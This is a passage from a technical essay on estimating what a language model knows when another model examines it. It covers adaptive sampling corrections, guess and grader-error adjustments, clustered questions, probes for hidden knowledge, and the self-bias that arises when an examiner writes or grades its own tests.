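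There is evidence on the other side too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that calls the results mixed, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had models make decisions about cases such as heart patients and explain them. Other models then used the explanations to predict the first models' decisions on similar cases. A model's own explanation removed between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the prediction errors than an explanation by a different model that had made the same decision. These experiments concern how a model behaves, though, and a model could know why it makes certain decisions without knowing which facts it lacks.

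In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each classifier used the internal states of either that model or a different one as it read the question. On full test sets, using the model's own states gave no consistent advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage in using the examinee's own internal states to predict its success. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's. They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the examinee's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did for facts, but not for mathematics. This makes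 sense if success with facts depends on what a particular model has memorised, while any model that reads a mathematics problem can detect how difficult it is.

Using a model's own states gave a very small advantage, from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC across four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions. For Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 from its own states and 0.50 from another model's, so even the better predictions were close to guessing. The test also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage because it includes only questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. On those questions, any sign that the other model will be right is a sign that the first will be wrong.

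Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. One model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly, and 41% on questions that only the other did. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 41%.

Xiao and colleagues' results are compatible with models having a small advantage at predicting themselves. Without the answers, the two large models had an average AUROC of 0.755 when predicting themselves and 0.743 when predicting each other. When they were given the answers, the order reversed, with 0.813 for themselves and 0.830 for each other. This is likely because a model that was confident in a wrong answer when writing it tends to be confident in it again when reading it.

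Models therefore probably have some privileged information about which facts they can recall, but too little for the examinee to predict its own answers well. An examiner that can read the examinee's internal states might use them on questions where similar models disagree. On other questions, the graded answers of the examinee and similar models are a much better basis for prediction.

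## From answers to an estimate of what the model knows

Predictions for single questions show where a model is likely to fail. To estimate how much it knows overall, an examiner has to turn graded answers into a percentage of a named body of facts. For example, someone else could check the claim that a model correctly answers open questions, in English and without access to documents, on 85% of the facts in Wikipedia's articles on European history, whereas "the model knows 85% of history" has no definite meaning.

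That statement should name the language because models often can't use in one language what they learned in another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on English and Arabic text with invented facts added, so they knew how often each fact had appeared in each language. Training on a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as training on it in the language of the question for a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% as much for a model with 7 billion.

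The statement should also make clear whether every fact counts equally. Suppose a model knows 95% of the facts about popular subjects and 50% of the rest, and popular subjects account for 10% of all facts but 90% of users' questions. The model knows 54.5% of the facts, but it can answer 90.5% of what people ask.

Once the target is clear, the raw score needs correcting for how the examiner chose the questions, for lucky guesses and for grading errors. The margin of error must be wider if many questions came from the same paragraph.

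### Correcting for an adaptive search

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions wrong on a tenth of all topics and 10% wrong on the others. If every topic contains the same number of facts, the true error rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%. If an adaptive search draws 80% of its questions from the weak topics, the measured error rate will be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%.

To recover the true rate, the examiner weights each answer by its topic group's share of the facts divided by that group's share of the questions. The table shows the result for 1,000 questions.

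| Topics | Share of facts | Questions | Wrong answers | Weight | Weighted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 800 | 480 | 0.125 | 60 |
| Other | 90% | 200 | 20 | 4.5 | 90 |

The weighted total is 150 wrong answers out of 1,000, or 15%. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 1,000 random questions, because only 200 questions covered nine tenths of the facts. A search that favors weak topics less heavily can be more precise than random sampling. With 15% of the questions on those topics, the standard error would have been 1.0.

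*Active Testing* (2021) introduced a way of choosing test questions adaptively to get a more precise estimate from fewer of them. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made it cheap enough for large models. Their method starts with a pool of N questions whose correct answers nobody has yet established. It draws M of them one at a time, favouring those on which a second model expects the examinee to do badly, and people supply the answers only for those. The estimate is

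R = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m, with v_m = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

Here ℓ_m measures the error on the m-th question (for example, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and q_m is the probability that the method would pick that question from those remaining. If all remaining questions were equally likely to be picked, every weight v_m is 1. If the pool is much larger than the test, v_m is close to 1/(N q_m). In that case, if the method was eight times as likely as a random draw to pick a question, that question counts for about an eighth, which is the weight of the weak topics in the table.

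On four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters could guide the choice of questions for one with 70 billion, so the guiding model can be weaker than the one being tested. The method did poorly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the test set. They also calculated 95% intervals from a single run, but these were slightly too narrow and contained the true value 88% of the time.

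A newer version, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), adds easily obtained predictions for the questions that nobody has graded. Suppose a predictor gives an error rate of 12% across the whole pool, and the reweighted answers show that its predictions were 3 percentage points too low on the questions asked. The estimate is then 15%. The graded answers correct for errors in the predictions, and the estimate is more precise when the predictions are good.

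Reweighting requires knowing how likely each question was to be selected, and many searches do not provide that information. In AutoBencher, GPT-4 proposes harder topics after seeing earlier scores, so nobody knows how likely it was to propose a given topic, such as Fordism. The search that Song and colleagues ran through Wikipedia starts with a random batch, but after that it can reach only paragraphs similar to earlier failures. Most of the encyclopedia then has no chance of being selected, and reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

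The simplest remedy is to set aside part of the budget for a random sample and base the overall estimate on that sample alone. With 200 random questions, the standard error in the example would be about 2.5 points, and the examiner could still use the other 800 questions to find gaps. If each topic's share of the facts is known, the examiner can also weight the topic scores by those shares, provided that it picked the questions within each topic at random. It should leave out the errors that first led it to search a topic, because they make the topic look weaker than it is.

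### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows a share k of the facts and picks at random among c options for the rest will score x = k + (1 − k)/c. Solving for k gives

k = (x − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c)

A score of 55% on four-option questions therefore suggests that the model knows (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 40% of the facts. It guessed on the other 60% and got a quarter of them right.

The formula assumes blind guessing, but a model can often rule out some of the options, so the formula can overestimate what it knows. Gaber and colleagues wrote four-option questions about invented facts, such as whether Arqous, an invented spice, comes from the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley or spinach. Models that had never read any of the facts scored 34% on such questions and 60% on a second set, about invented people with common names. By the formula, they knew 12% of the facts in the first set and 47% in the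 second, although they could not have known any. Gaber and colleagues suspect that text about real people with the same names, or flaws in the questions, revealed some answers.

A better correction replaces 1/c with the model's score on comparable facts that it cannot know. If that score is 34% and the model gets 55% correct, the estimated share of facts it knows is (0.55 − 0.34)/0.66 = 32%, rather than the standard formula's 40%. The standard formula can also underestimate what a model knows. This happens when a model that doesn't know the answer tends to pick a plausible wrong option, as it might pick Sydney for Australia's capital, and so scores below chance on such questions.

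### Correcting for grading errors

Open questions make lucky guesses rarer, but they need a grader that can judge free text, and such graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the examinee is right 60% of the time, the grader will accept 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of its answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for working backwards:

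θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In this formula, θ is the true share of correct answers, p is the share of all answers the grader accepts, q₁ is the share of correct answers it accepts (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects (its specificity). In the example, θ = (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 60%.

The correction is small here only because the two kinds of grading error nearly cancel. An imperfect grader makes strong and weak models look more alike than they are. With the same grader, a model that is right 95% of the time would score 86.5%, which almost triples its apparent error rate, and a model that is right 20% of the time would score 34%.

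To learn a grader's error rates, people have to mark a sample of the same answers, and a small sample adds a lot of uncertainty. With exact error rates, the estimate from 1,000 answers would have a standard error of 2.2 points. With rates estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the standard error would be 4.1 points. Reusing one set of human marks to test several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors with each of them, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. The correction also becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

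Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the uncertainty by limiting how bad the grader can be. People mark a small sample of answers, and the grader marks the same sample and many more. The method then estimates three numbers: the examinee's error rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. It chooses the values that make all the marks most probable, while keeping the two grader rates within ranges derived from the human marks. For example, if the grader flagged 18 of the 20 answers that people had marked wrong, the share of wrong answers it flags must lie between 0.78 and 0.94. This range narrows as people mark more answers.

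These ranges are 75% intervals, so they will sometimes miss the true rate and bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for an estimate that varies less when human marks are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, which makes the typical error only about 5% smaller. The reduction in mean squared error reached roughly 30% when they fitted separate rates for the grader's more and less confident judgements. They didn't test factual questions, but a grader is probably less reliable on obscure facts than on famous ones, so separate rates should help there too.

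When an estimate needs several corrections, the examiner should correct for grading errors and lucky guesses within each group of topics before reweighting the groups, because the rates of both can differ between topics. It will seldom have to correct for both, since a program can mark multiple-choice answers almost without error, and a model rarely guesses the right answer to an open question about a name or a date.

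### Correcting for questions from the same paragraph

Song and colleagues asked 25 questions about each paragraph, so 1,000 questions would cover only 40 paragraphs. Answers about the same paragraph tend to be right or wrong together, which makes each one less informative. The intra-class correlation ρ measures this tendency. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups, which here are paragraphs. With n questions in groups of m, the effective number of independent questions is

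n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 172. If the model got 60% right, the 95% margin of error is about ±7.3 percentage points, compared with ±3.0 if all 1,000 answers were independent.

More questions about the same 40 paragraphs would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 40/0.2 = 200. If the examiner instead asked five questions about each of 200 paragraphs, the same 1,000 questions would have an effective number of 556. Asking many questions about one paragraph is useful for deciding whether that paragraph is a weak spot, but it is a poor way to estimate an overall share.

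The effective number also depends on what the examiner wants to estimate. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An examiner therefore cannot use one effective number for every figure it reports.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the answers themselves, so the examiner does not have to know ρ in advance. If every paragraph has the same number of questions, the examiner can simply calculate one score per paragraph and treat the 40 scores as the sample. Several wordings of one question also form a group, so ten wordings of a question about one fact should not be counted as tests of ten facts.

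### What answers cannot show

Even a perfectly corrected estimate describes only what a model can answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also have hidden knowledge, meaning facts they know but don't show in their answers. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. If none of a model's answers to a question was correct, the researchers added the correct one.

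The researchers then paired every correct answer with every wrong one and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. The external scores came from the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call an answer true when asked. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to judge an answer from the model's internal state.

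One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus; B58 is also the code for a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The list contained two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs by output probability, in five by the model's own true-or-false judgements, and in all eight by the probe.

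On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These results are good evidence that a model's internal states contain information about the right answer that its replies do not convey. It is less clear that the model knows the fact, because the probe only had to pick out the answer from a list. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, so it may have learned general signs of a plausible answer. The method is impractical for most examinations because it needs access to those internal states and 1,000 graded answers per question.

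Calderon and colleagues tested for stored facts without using internal states. They showed a model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the answer. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A passage can make an answer easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. An examiner could report that the same model knows about 97% or about 70% of the same facts, depending on whether it shows the model the passage or asks ordinary questions without letting it reason first.

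### Testing the map on new questions

The examiner can test a finished map on questions not used to make it, just as it can test its predictions for single questions. If the map shows 40% accuracy on weak topics and 90% elsewhere, then 100 new questions of each kind should produce about 40 correct answers (give or take 10) on the weak topics and 90 (give or take 6) on the others.

Topics that look weak need to be retested with new questions, because some look weak by chance. If a model's true error rate is 30% on each of 1,000 topics, and the examiner asks ten questions per topic, the model will miss six or more on about 47 topics. A map would show these as gaps, and they would disappear in a second test. *EvalTree* (2025), which finds a model's weaknesses from its test results, therefore uses a separate set of questions to measure performance on the weaknesses it reports.

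This check cannot reveal faults that both sets of questions share. If the examiner writes bad answer keys for medieval coins, the new questions on coins will have bad keys too, and the false gap will reappear. *EvalTree* also includes a test that uses made-up results for an imaginary model with chosen weaknesses. This shows whether the method can find those weaknesses in a table of results, but it does not test how questions are written, answered and graded.

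### Testing the map with invented facts

Researchers can test the whole process by training the examinee on some invented facts and withholding similar ones. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented profiles of 20,000 people, including their birthplaces, universities and employers, and trained small models on 10,000 of the profiles. They then tried to tell from a model's confidence or internal states whether it had learned about the person in a question.

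Some of these methods worked well when surnames had nothing to do with the other details. Most became unreliable when a surname determined a detail 90% of the time, for example when names ending in "-kov" usually went with Russian birthplaces. A model that has learned such a pattern gives confident answers about people it has never read about. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were no better at declining to answer questions about unfamiliar people. An answer key would not solve the problem either, because a model that followed the pattern would be right about roughly 90% of the withheld people. Only the withheld profiles show how much of the score comes from the pattern rather than from memory.

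An examiner's estimate of what a model knows also depends on the form of the questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. During training, the models could tell true statements from false ones before they could answer open questions, so at one stage a yes-or-no test would have shown considerable knowledge and an open test almost none. When the researchers changed the answers in the training text, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and the new one as true. A yes-or-no test therefore has to include outdated answers as well as correct ones.

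Teaching a fact does not guarantee that the model learns it. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed training documents about particular facts, and found that models sometimes failed to learn a fact from added documents or learned it despite the removals. If an invented fact is withheld from training, researchers can be fairly sure the model doesn't know it, because the model can only guess. They can be less sure that a model knows an invented fact it was taught, though repetition helps. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on invented facts rose from 34% for those a model had never read to 96% for those it had read most often, about 1,000 times.

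All these studies used fixed sets of questions, so none tested whether an examiner could find the boundary by choosing its own questions. Such a test could be built from existing materials. *FictionalQA*, by Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), contains documents about fictional events with matching questions and answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) provides a design for teaching a model one part of an invented set and withholding another. The examiner would receive all the documents without being told which the examinee had read.

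Suppose the examinee has thoroughly learned 500 facts and never seen another 500, and the examiner marks 430 of the first group and 60 of the second as known. Its overall estimate of 49% would be close to the true 50%, even though it misclassified 130 facts. The test should therefore report the error rate for each group as well as the total.

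## How the examiner's own knowledge distorts the result

Invented facts can show how accurate an examiner's estimate is, but in an ordinary examination nobody has a list of what the examinee knows. When the examiner works from memory, its own knowledge can change the result by limiting which questions it can ask and determining which answers it counts as correct.

### Facts the examiner never asks about

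Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 facts. The examiner knows 600 of them, the examinee knows 300, and they have 270 in common. If the examiner asks about everything it knows, the examinee gets 270 out of 600 right, or 45%, although it knows only 30% of the subject. The examiner never asks about the 30 facts that only the examinee knows.

The score is too high because the two models tend to know the same facts, as models usually do when they have all been trained on more text about famous subjects than obscure ones. The examinee knows only 7.5% of the 400 facts that the examiner doesn't know. If the examinee's knowledge were independent of the examiner's, they would have about 180 facts in common, and the score would be the correct 30%.

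The examiner can't work out the size of this error from its own questions. They show that the examinee knows 270 facts but provide no evidence about the other 400, so the true share of facts it knows could be anywhere from 27% to 67%.

The same problem can put two examinees in the wrong order. A second examinee that knows 320 facts, but shares only 240 of them with the examiner, would score 40% and rank below the first. This could happen if the first examinee had learned from much the same text as the examiner. An examiner that took its own test would score 100%, although it knows only 60% of the subject.

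### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose the examiner also writes questions about 100 facts that it thinks it knows but has wrong. The examinee knows ten of these facts and makes the same mistake as the examiner on 40 of the others.

| Facts | Number | Examinee knows | Examiner marks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner knows | 600 | 270 | 270 |
| Examiner is mistaken | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Examiner doesn't ask | 300 | 20 | – |
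| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 310 of 700 |

The examinee scores 44%, but with a correct key it would have scored 40% on the same 700 questions. The mistakes in the key therefore add a four-point error to the error from coverage. If the examinee had made none of the examiner's mistakes, the faulty key would have lowered its score from 40% to 39%.

Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, though they rarely repeat a person's slip in an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes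 from errors in MMLU's answer key, since two strong models marked wrong for the same answer may both be right.

When the examiner's answers serve as the key, the error in the examinee's score is

measured score − true score = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(examinee right, examiner wrong)

Suppose the examiner grades against its own answers, which are right on 80% of questions. The examinee is right on 50%, including 5% that the examiner gets wrong, so both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the examinee gains 9 points for shared errors and loses 5 for correct answers marked wrong, for a score of 54%. A close relative of the examiner that is also right on 50%, but repeats the examiner's wrong answer 90% of the time, would score 58.5%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern when they used models' answers as keys. Each key overstated the accuracy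 of models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of better ones.

### How much a model gains on its own test

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain on tests they wrote themselves. Because tests differ in difficulty, the researchers divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, and called the result relative performance. A model's self-bias is its relative performance on its own test minus its relative performance on a test written by people. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, has a relative performance of 1.10. If it scores 50% on the human-written test and the reference models also average 50%, its relative performance there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10.

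Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60%, these values correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. Some of the models had probably seen the human tests in training, which distorts the baseline.

Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately:

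- Wrong labels: the model supplied the answer key for questions written by people.
- Question domain: the model wrote the questions, but OpenAI's o3-mini reworded them and supplied the key, standing in for human annotators.
- Language style: the model reworded human questions and kept the human key.

| Cause | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
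| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

The shares are rough estimates. In mathematics the three effects add up to 0.137, a third more than the self-bias they are meant to explain, so they must overlap. The labelling experiment may also exaggerate the role of wrong labels, because the models had to answer questions they hadn't chosen and would probably make fewer mistakes on questions they chose themselves.

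The effect of question domain is probably larger when the examiner tests general knowledge. Yuan and colleagues gave each model a description of a narrow task, such as algebra, which left it little freedom to choose topics it knew well. An examiner that may ask about anything can keep to such topics much more easily.

The researchers also proved that models agree with their own labels, on average, at least as often as with labels from a model drawn at random from the group. For T models, where p_i(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, the difference is

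(1 / 2T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer alike. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a model gains by being consistent with itself, whether or not it is right. The result holds for the group's average but not for every model. For example, a model that splits 60 to 40 between two answers agrees with its own labels 52% of the time, but it agrees with the labels of a model that splits 90 to 10 in the same direction 58% of the time.

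### Three translators that each rank themselves first

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich found a stronger effect in translation, where quality is a matter of judgement. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where lower is better and tied translations share the better rank.

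| Translator | Gemini as examiner | GPT-4.1 as examiner | Claude as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. Among individual languages, the only exception to this self-preference was Kurdish, where Gemini ranked itself about where the other two models ranked it. No humans graded these texts, so the results show how far the models disagree about their own quality, but not which of them is right.

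Xu and colleagues also tested writing and grading separately. An independent scoring program graded translations of the models' texts, and the models graded translations of texts written by people. The next table shows how many ranks higher each model placed on its own test than on the other models' tests.

| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
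| Grading only (human texts) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writing and grading | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All three models gained more from writing and grading together than from writing alone, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But only Claude gained more from the combination than from grading alone. Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained more from grading alone than from the combination. The texts were different, so these results are not strictly comparable, but the two effects clearly don't simply add together.

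The researchers trace the writing effect to a lack of variety. In languages they know poorly, the models reuse a few phrases of their own, which they then translate better than other models do. Of Gemini's texts, 22.3% were badly repetitive, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Most of the self-bias disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. On open-ended chat questions in English and Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it. For factual questions in English, the examiner's phrasing is therefore probably a smaller problem than its knowledge.

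### Writing a question together with its answer

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues had each model write a text together with a reference translation, and they compared this with asking for the text alone. The scoring program counts errors, so a lower score is better. Translations from Bemba scored 8.49 when Gemini wrote only the text and 2.73 when it also had to supply a translation. GPT-4.1's scores went from 5.33 to 4.76 and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89. The researchers conclude that a model that must supply a translation avoids texts it can't translate well.

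These scores alone don't show whether the texts became easier to translate for the model that wrote them in particular, or for every translator. Asking for only the text didn't remove the self-bias either. For Bemba, Claude's advantage was 0.62 ranks when it wrote both and 0.76 when it wrote only the text.

The order in which the examiner writes the question and answer also matters for factual questions. An examiner that writes them together tends to start from a fact it can state, which limits what the questions cover. Writing the question first brings in more facts the examiner can't supply, so more of the reference answers will be wrong if it then answers from memory. Only an outside source for the answers can reduce both problems.

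### Studies that find little self-bias

Several recent studies find hardly any advantage for the question writer. In *DevBench* (2026), a test of code completion, three models from different companies each wrote 684 tasks, and models from the writer's family had a small advantage that was not statistically significant. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), where models look for the sentence that doesn't belong in a text, GPT and Gemini models did slightly worse than others on tests from their own family, and Claude models did slightly better.

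In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 recent models each write 35 questions, answer all 420 and grade the answers from 1 to 10. Excluding self-grades, models scored on average only 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on the others. The difference ranged from +0.41 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.47 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

These results are easier to reconcile with the larger effects if the bias comes mainly from the answer key rather than the questions. In Margalit and colleagues' study, the model that wrote the questions supplied no answer key, and its grades of its own answers didn't count, so it couldn't get credit for its own mistakes. This fits the finding that wrong labels cause most of the self-bias. A model that writes questions but has no part in deciding which answers are correct is a much fairer examiner, although its choice of topics still affects the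 result.

### Ranking models, measuring a level and locating gaps

The examiner's knowledge can distort the result even when the examiner has no score of its own to inflate, as in most examinations of a weaker model. The harm depends on whether the aim is to rank several models, measure how much one model knows, or find out what that model doesn't know.

| Distortion | Ranking models | Measuring a level | Locating gaps |
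|---|---|---|---|
| The examiner asks only about what it knows | Favours models with similar knowledge | Usually too high | Misses gaps outside the examiner's knowledge |
| The key contains the examiner's mistakes | Favours models that make the same mistakes | Too high or too low | Hides shared mistakes and creates false gaps |
| The wording suits the examiner | May slightly favour its relatives | Probably little effect | Makes a misread question look like a gap |

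The examiner's errors distort rankings the least, because an error that affects all examinees equally leaves their order unchanged. Xu and colleagues had their three models examine three weaker ones on Bemba. All three examiners ranked Gemma3-27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B last, although GPT-4.1 rated Qwen lower than the others did. The researchers conclude that strong models can reliably rank much weaker ones when the differences in quality are large. Their evidence is that the examiners agreed, but the examiners could all have made the same mistake.

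Rankings are less reliable when the models perform similarly. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The rankings on generated and human-written tests differed substantially, and for some combinations of dataset and measure they were closer to opposite than to identical. With only five models, a few swaps between models that perform almost equally well are enough to produce such a result.

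An absolute level depends much more on the examiner. In 2023, Bai and colleagues had four models write 100 questions each and grade the other three models' answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks.

| Examinee | Claude as examiner | ChatGPT as examiner | Bard as examiner | Vicuna-13B as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| ChatGPT | 41 | – | 100 | 95 |
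| Bard | 41 | 99 | – | 92 |
| Vicuna-13B | 42 | 98 | 99 | – |

ChatGPT got full marks on 41% of Claude's questions and 100% of Bard's. Claude may have asked harder questions or graded more strictly, but we can't tell which from the table. A statement such as "ChatGPT answers 41% correctly" therefore means little without the examiner's questions and grading rules.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in tests of search engines. Scores rose by an estimated 0.21 on a common scale from 0 to 1 when GPT-4 instead of people judged which documents were relevant. Systems built on GPT models gained about 0.02 more than others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons, though they tested only 82 search queries,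 18 of them written by GPT-4.

The examiner's errors most distort the map of what the weaker model doesn't know, because errors on individual facts don't cancel out there as they can in a total score. In the example with the faulty key, the total was only four points too high for the questions asked, but the examiner marked 50 facts wrongly. It reported ten gaps that didn't exist and missed 40 that did. The missed gaps are particularly harmful because the weaker model's wrong beliefs appear on the map as knowledge.

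### Pooling several examiners

A second examiner can ask about facts that the first one doesn't know. Suppose the second examiner also knows 600 of the 1,000 facts, 450 of which the first knows too. Together they can ask about 750. If the examinee knows 12 of the 150 new facts, its combined score is 282/750, or 38%. That is closer to the true 30% than the first examiner's 45%, but neither examiner can ask about the other 18 facts that the examinee knows.

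Additional examiners may contribute fewer new questions than they write, because models tend to think of the same ones. A human annotator merged exact copies and paraphrases among the 420 questions in Margalit and colleagues' study, which left 346 distinct tasks. Repetition was especially common among factual questions and logic puzzles.

In addition to pooling, Yuan and colleagues had the models draw up a shared list of topics, reword one another's questions (cross-paraphrase) and reconsider their labels after seeing the other models' answers (label correction). The table shows the effect in mathematics. The correlation is between 16 models' scores on the generated test and their scores on a human one.

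| Remedy | Self-bias | Correlation with human test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Shared topics | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Cross-paraphrase | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Label correction | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three changes | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, pooled with weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Most of the fall in self-bias came from pooling the tests, and dilution explains much of it. If a model has a self-bias of 0.10 on its own test and none on the others, its self-bias is about 0.033 on an equal mixture of three tests and 0.014 on an equal mixture of seven. The measured values for equal mixtures were 0.031 and 0.008.

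The weighted version starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the pooled test. It then gives more weight to tests whose results correlate well with the pooled results, recalculates the scores and repeats until the weights stop changing. This helps when one examiner differs from the rest because it is biased. But if most of the examiners share an error, the method gives more weight to them and less to the one that is right.

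The full procedure raised the correlation with human tests from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009, averaged over three subjects and two methods of writing questions. It used about 30% more tokens. The higher correlation is good evidence that the procedure compares models better, but not that the scores themselves are accurate, because the correlation would be the same if every score were 20 points too high.

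### Rewording questions and correcting labels

Cross-paraphrase lowered self-bias in mathematics by about a tenth but slightly raised it in common-sense reasoning, from 0.110 to 0.111. This modest effect is what one would expect if style is the smallest of the three causes. Having another model reword a question can also introduce that model's habits, as Xu and colleagues note, or a new flaw.

In the translation study, choosing varied texts worked better than random selection, but not for every model. Xu and colleagues kept the 50 texts in each set of 200 that least resembled the rest. When the independent program did the grading, GPT-4.1's self-bias was 0.30 ranks on the most repetitive texts and 0.20 on the most varied. More varied texts hardly helped when GPT-4.1 also did the grading, as its self-bias was 0.28 on the most repetitive texts and 0.27 on the most varied.

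Wrong labels seemed to account for two thirds of the self-bias in mathematics, but label correction reduced it by only 8%. This may be because the method corrected few labels. The share of correct labels in mathematics rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, according to o3-mini, and fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash. About one label in nine was still wrong. In language understanding, label correction reduced self-bias by 27%.

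### Peer examination

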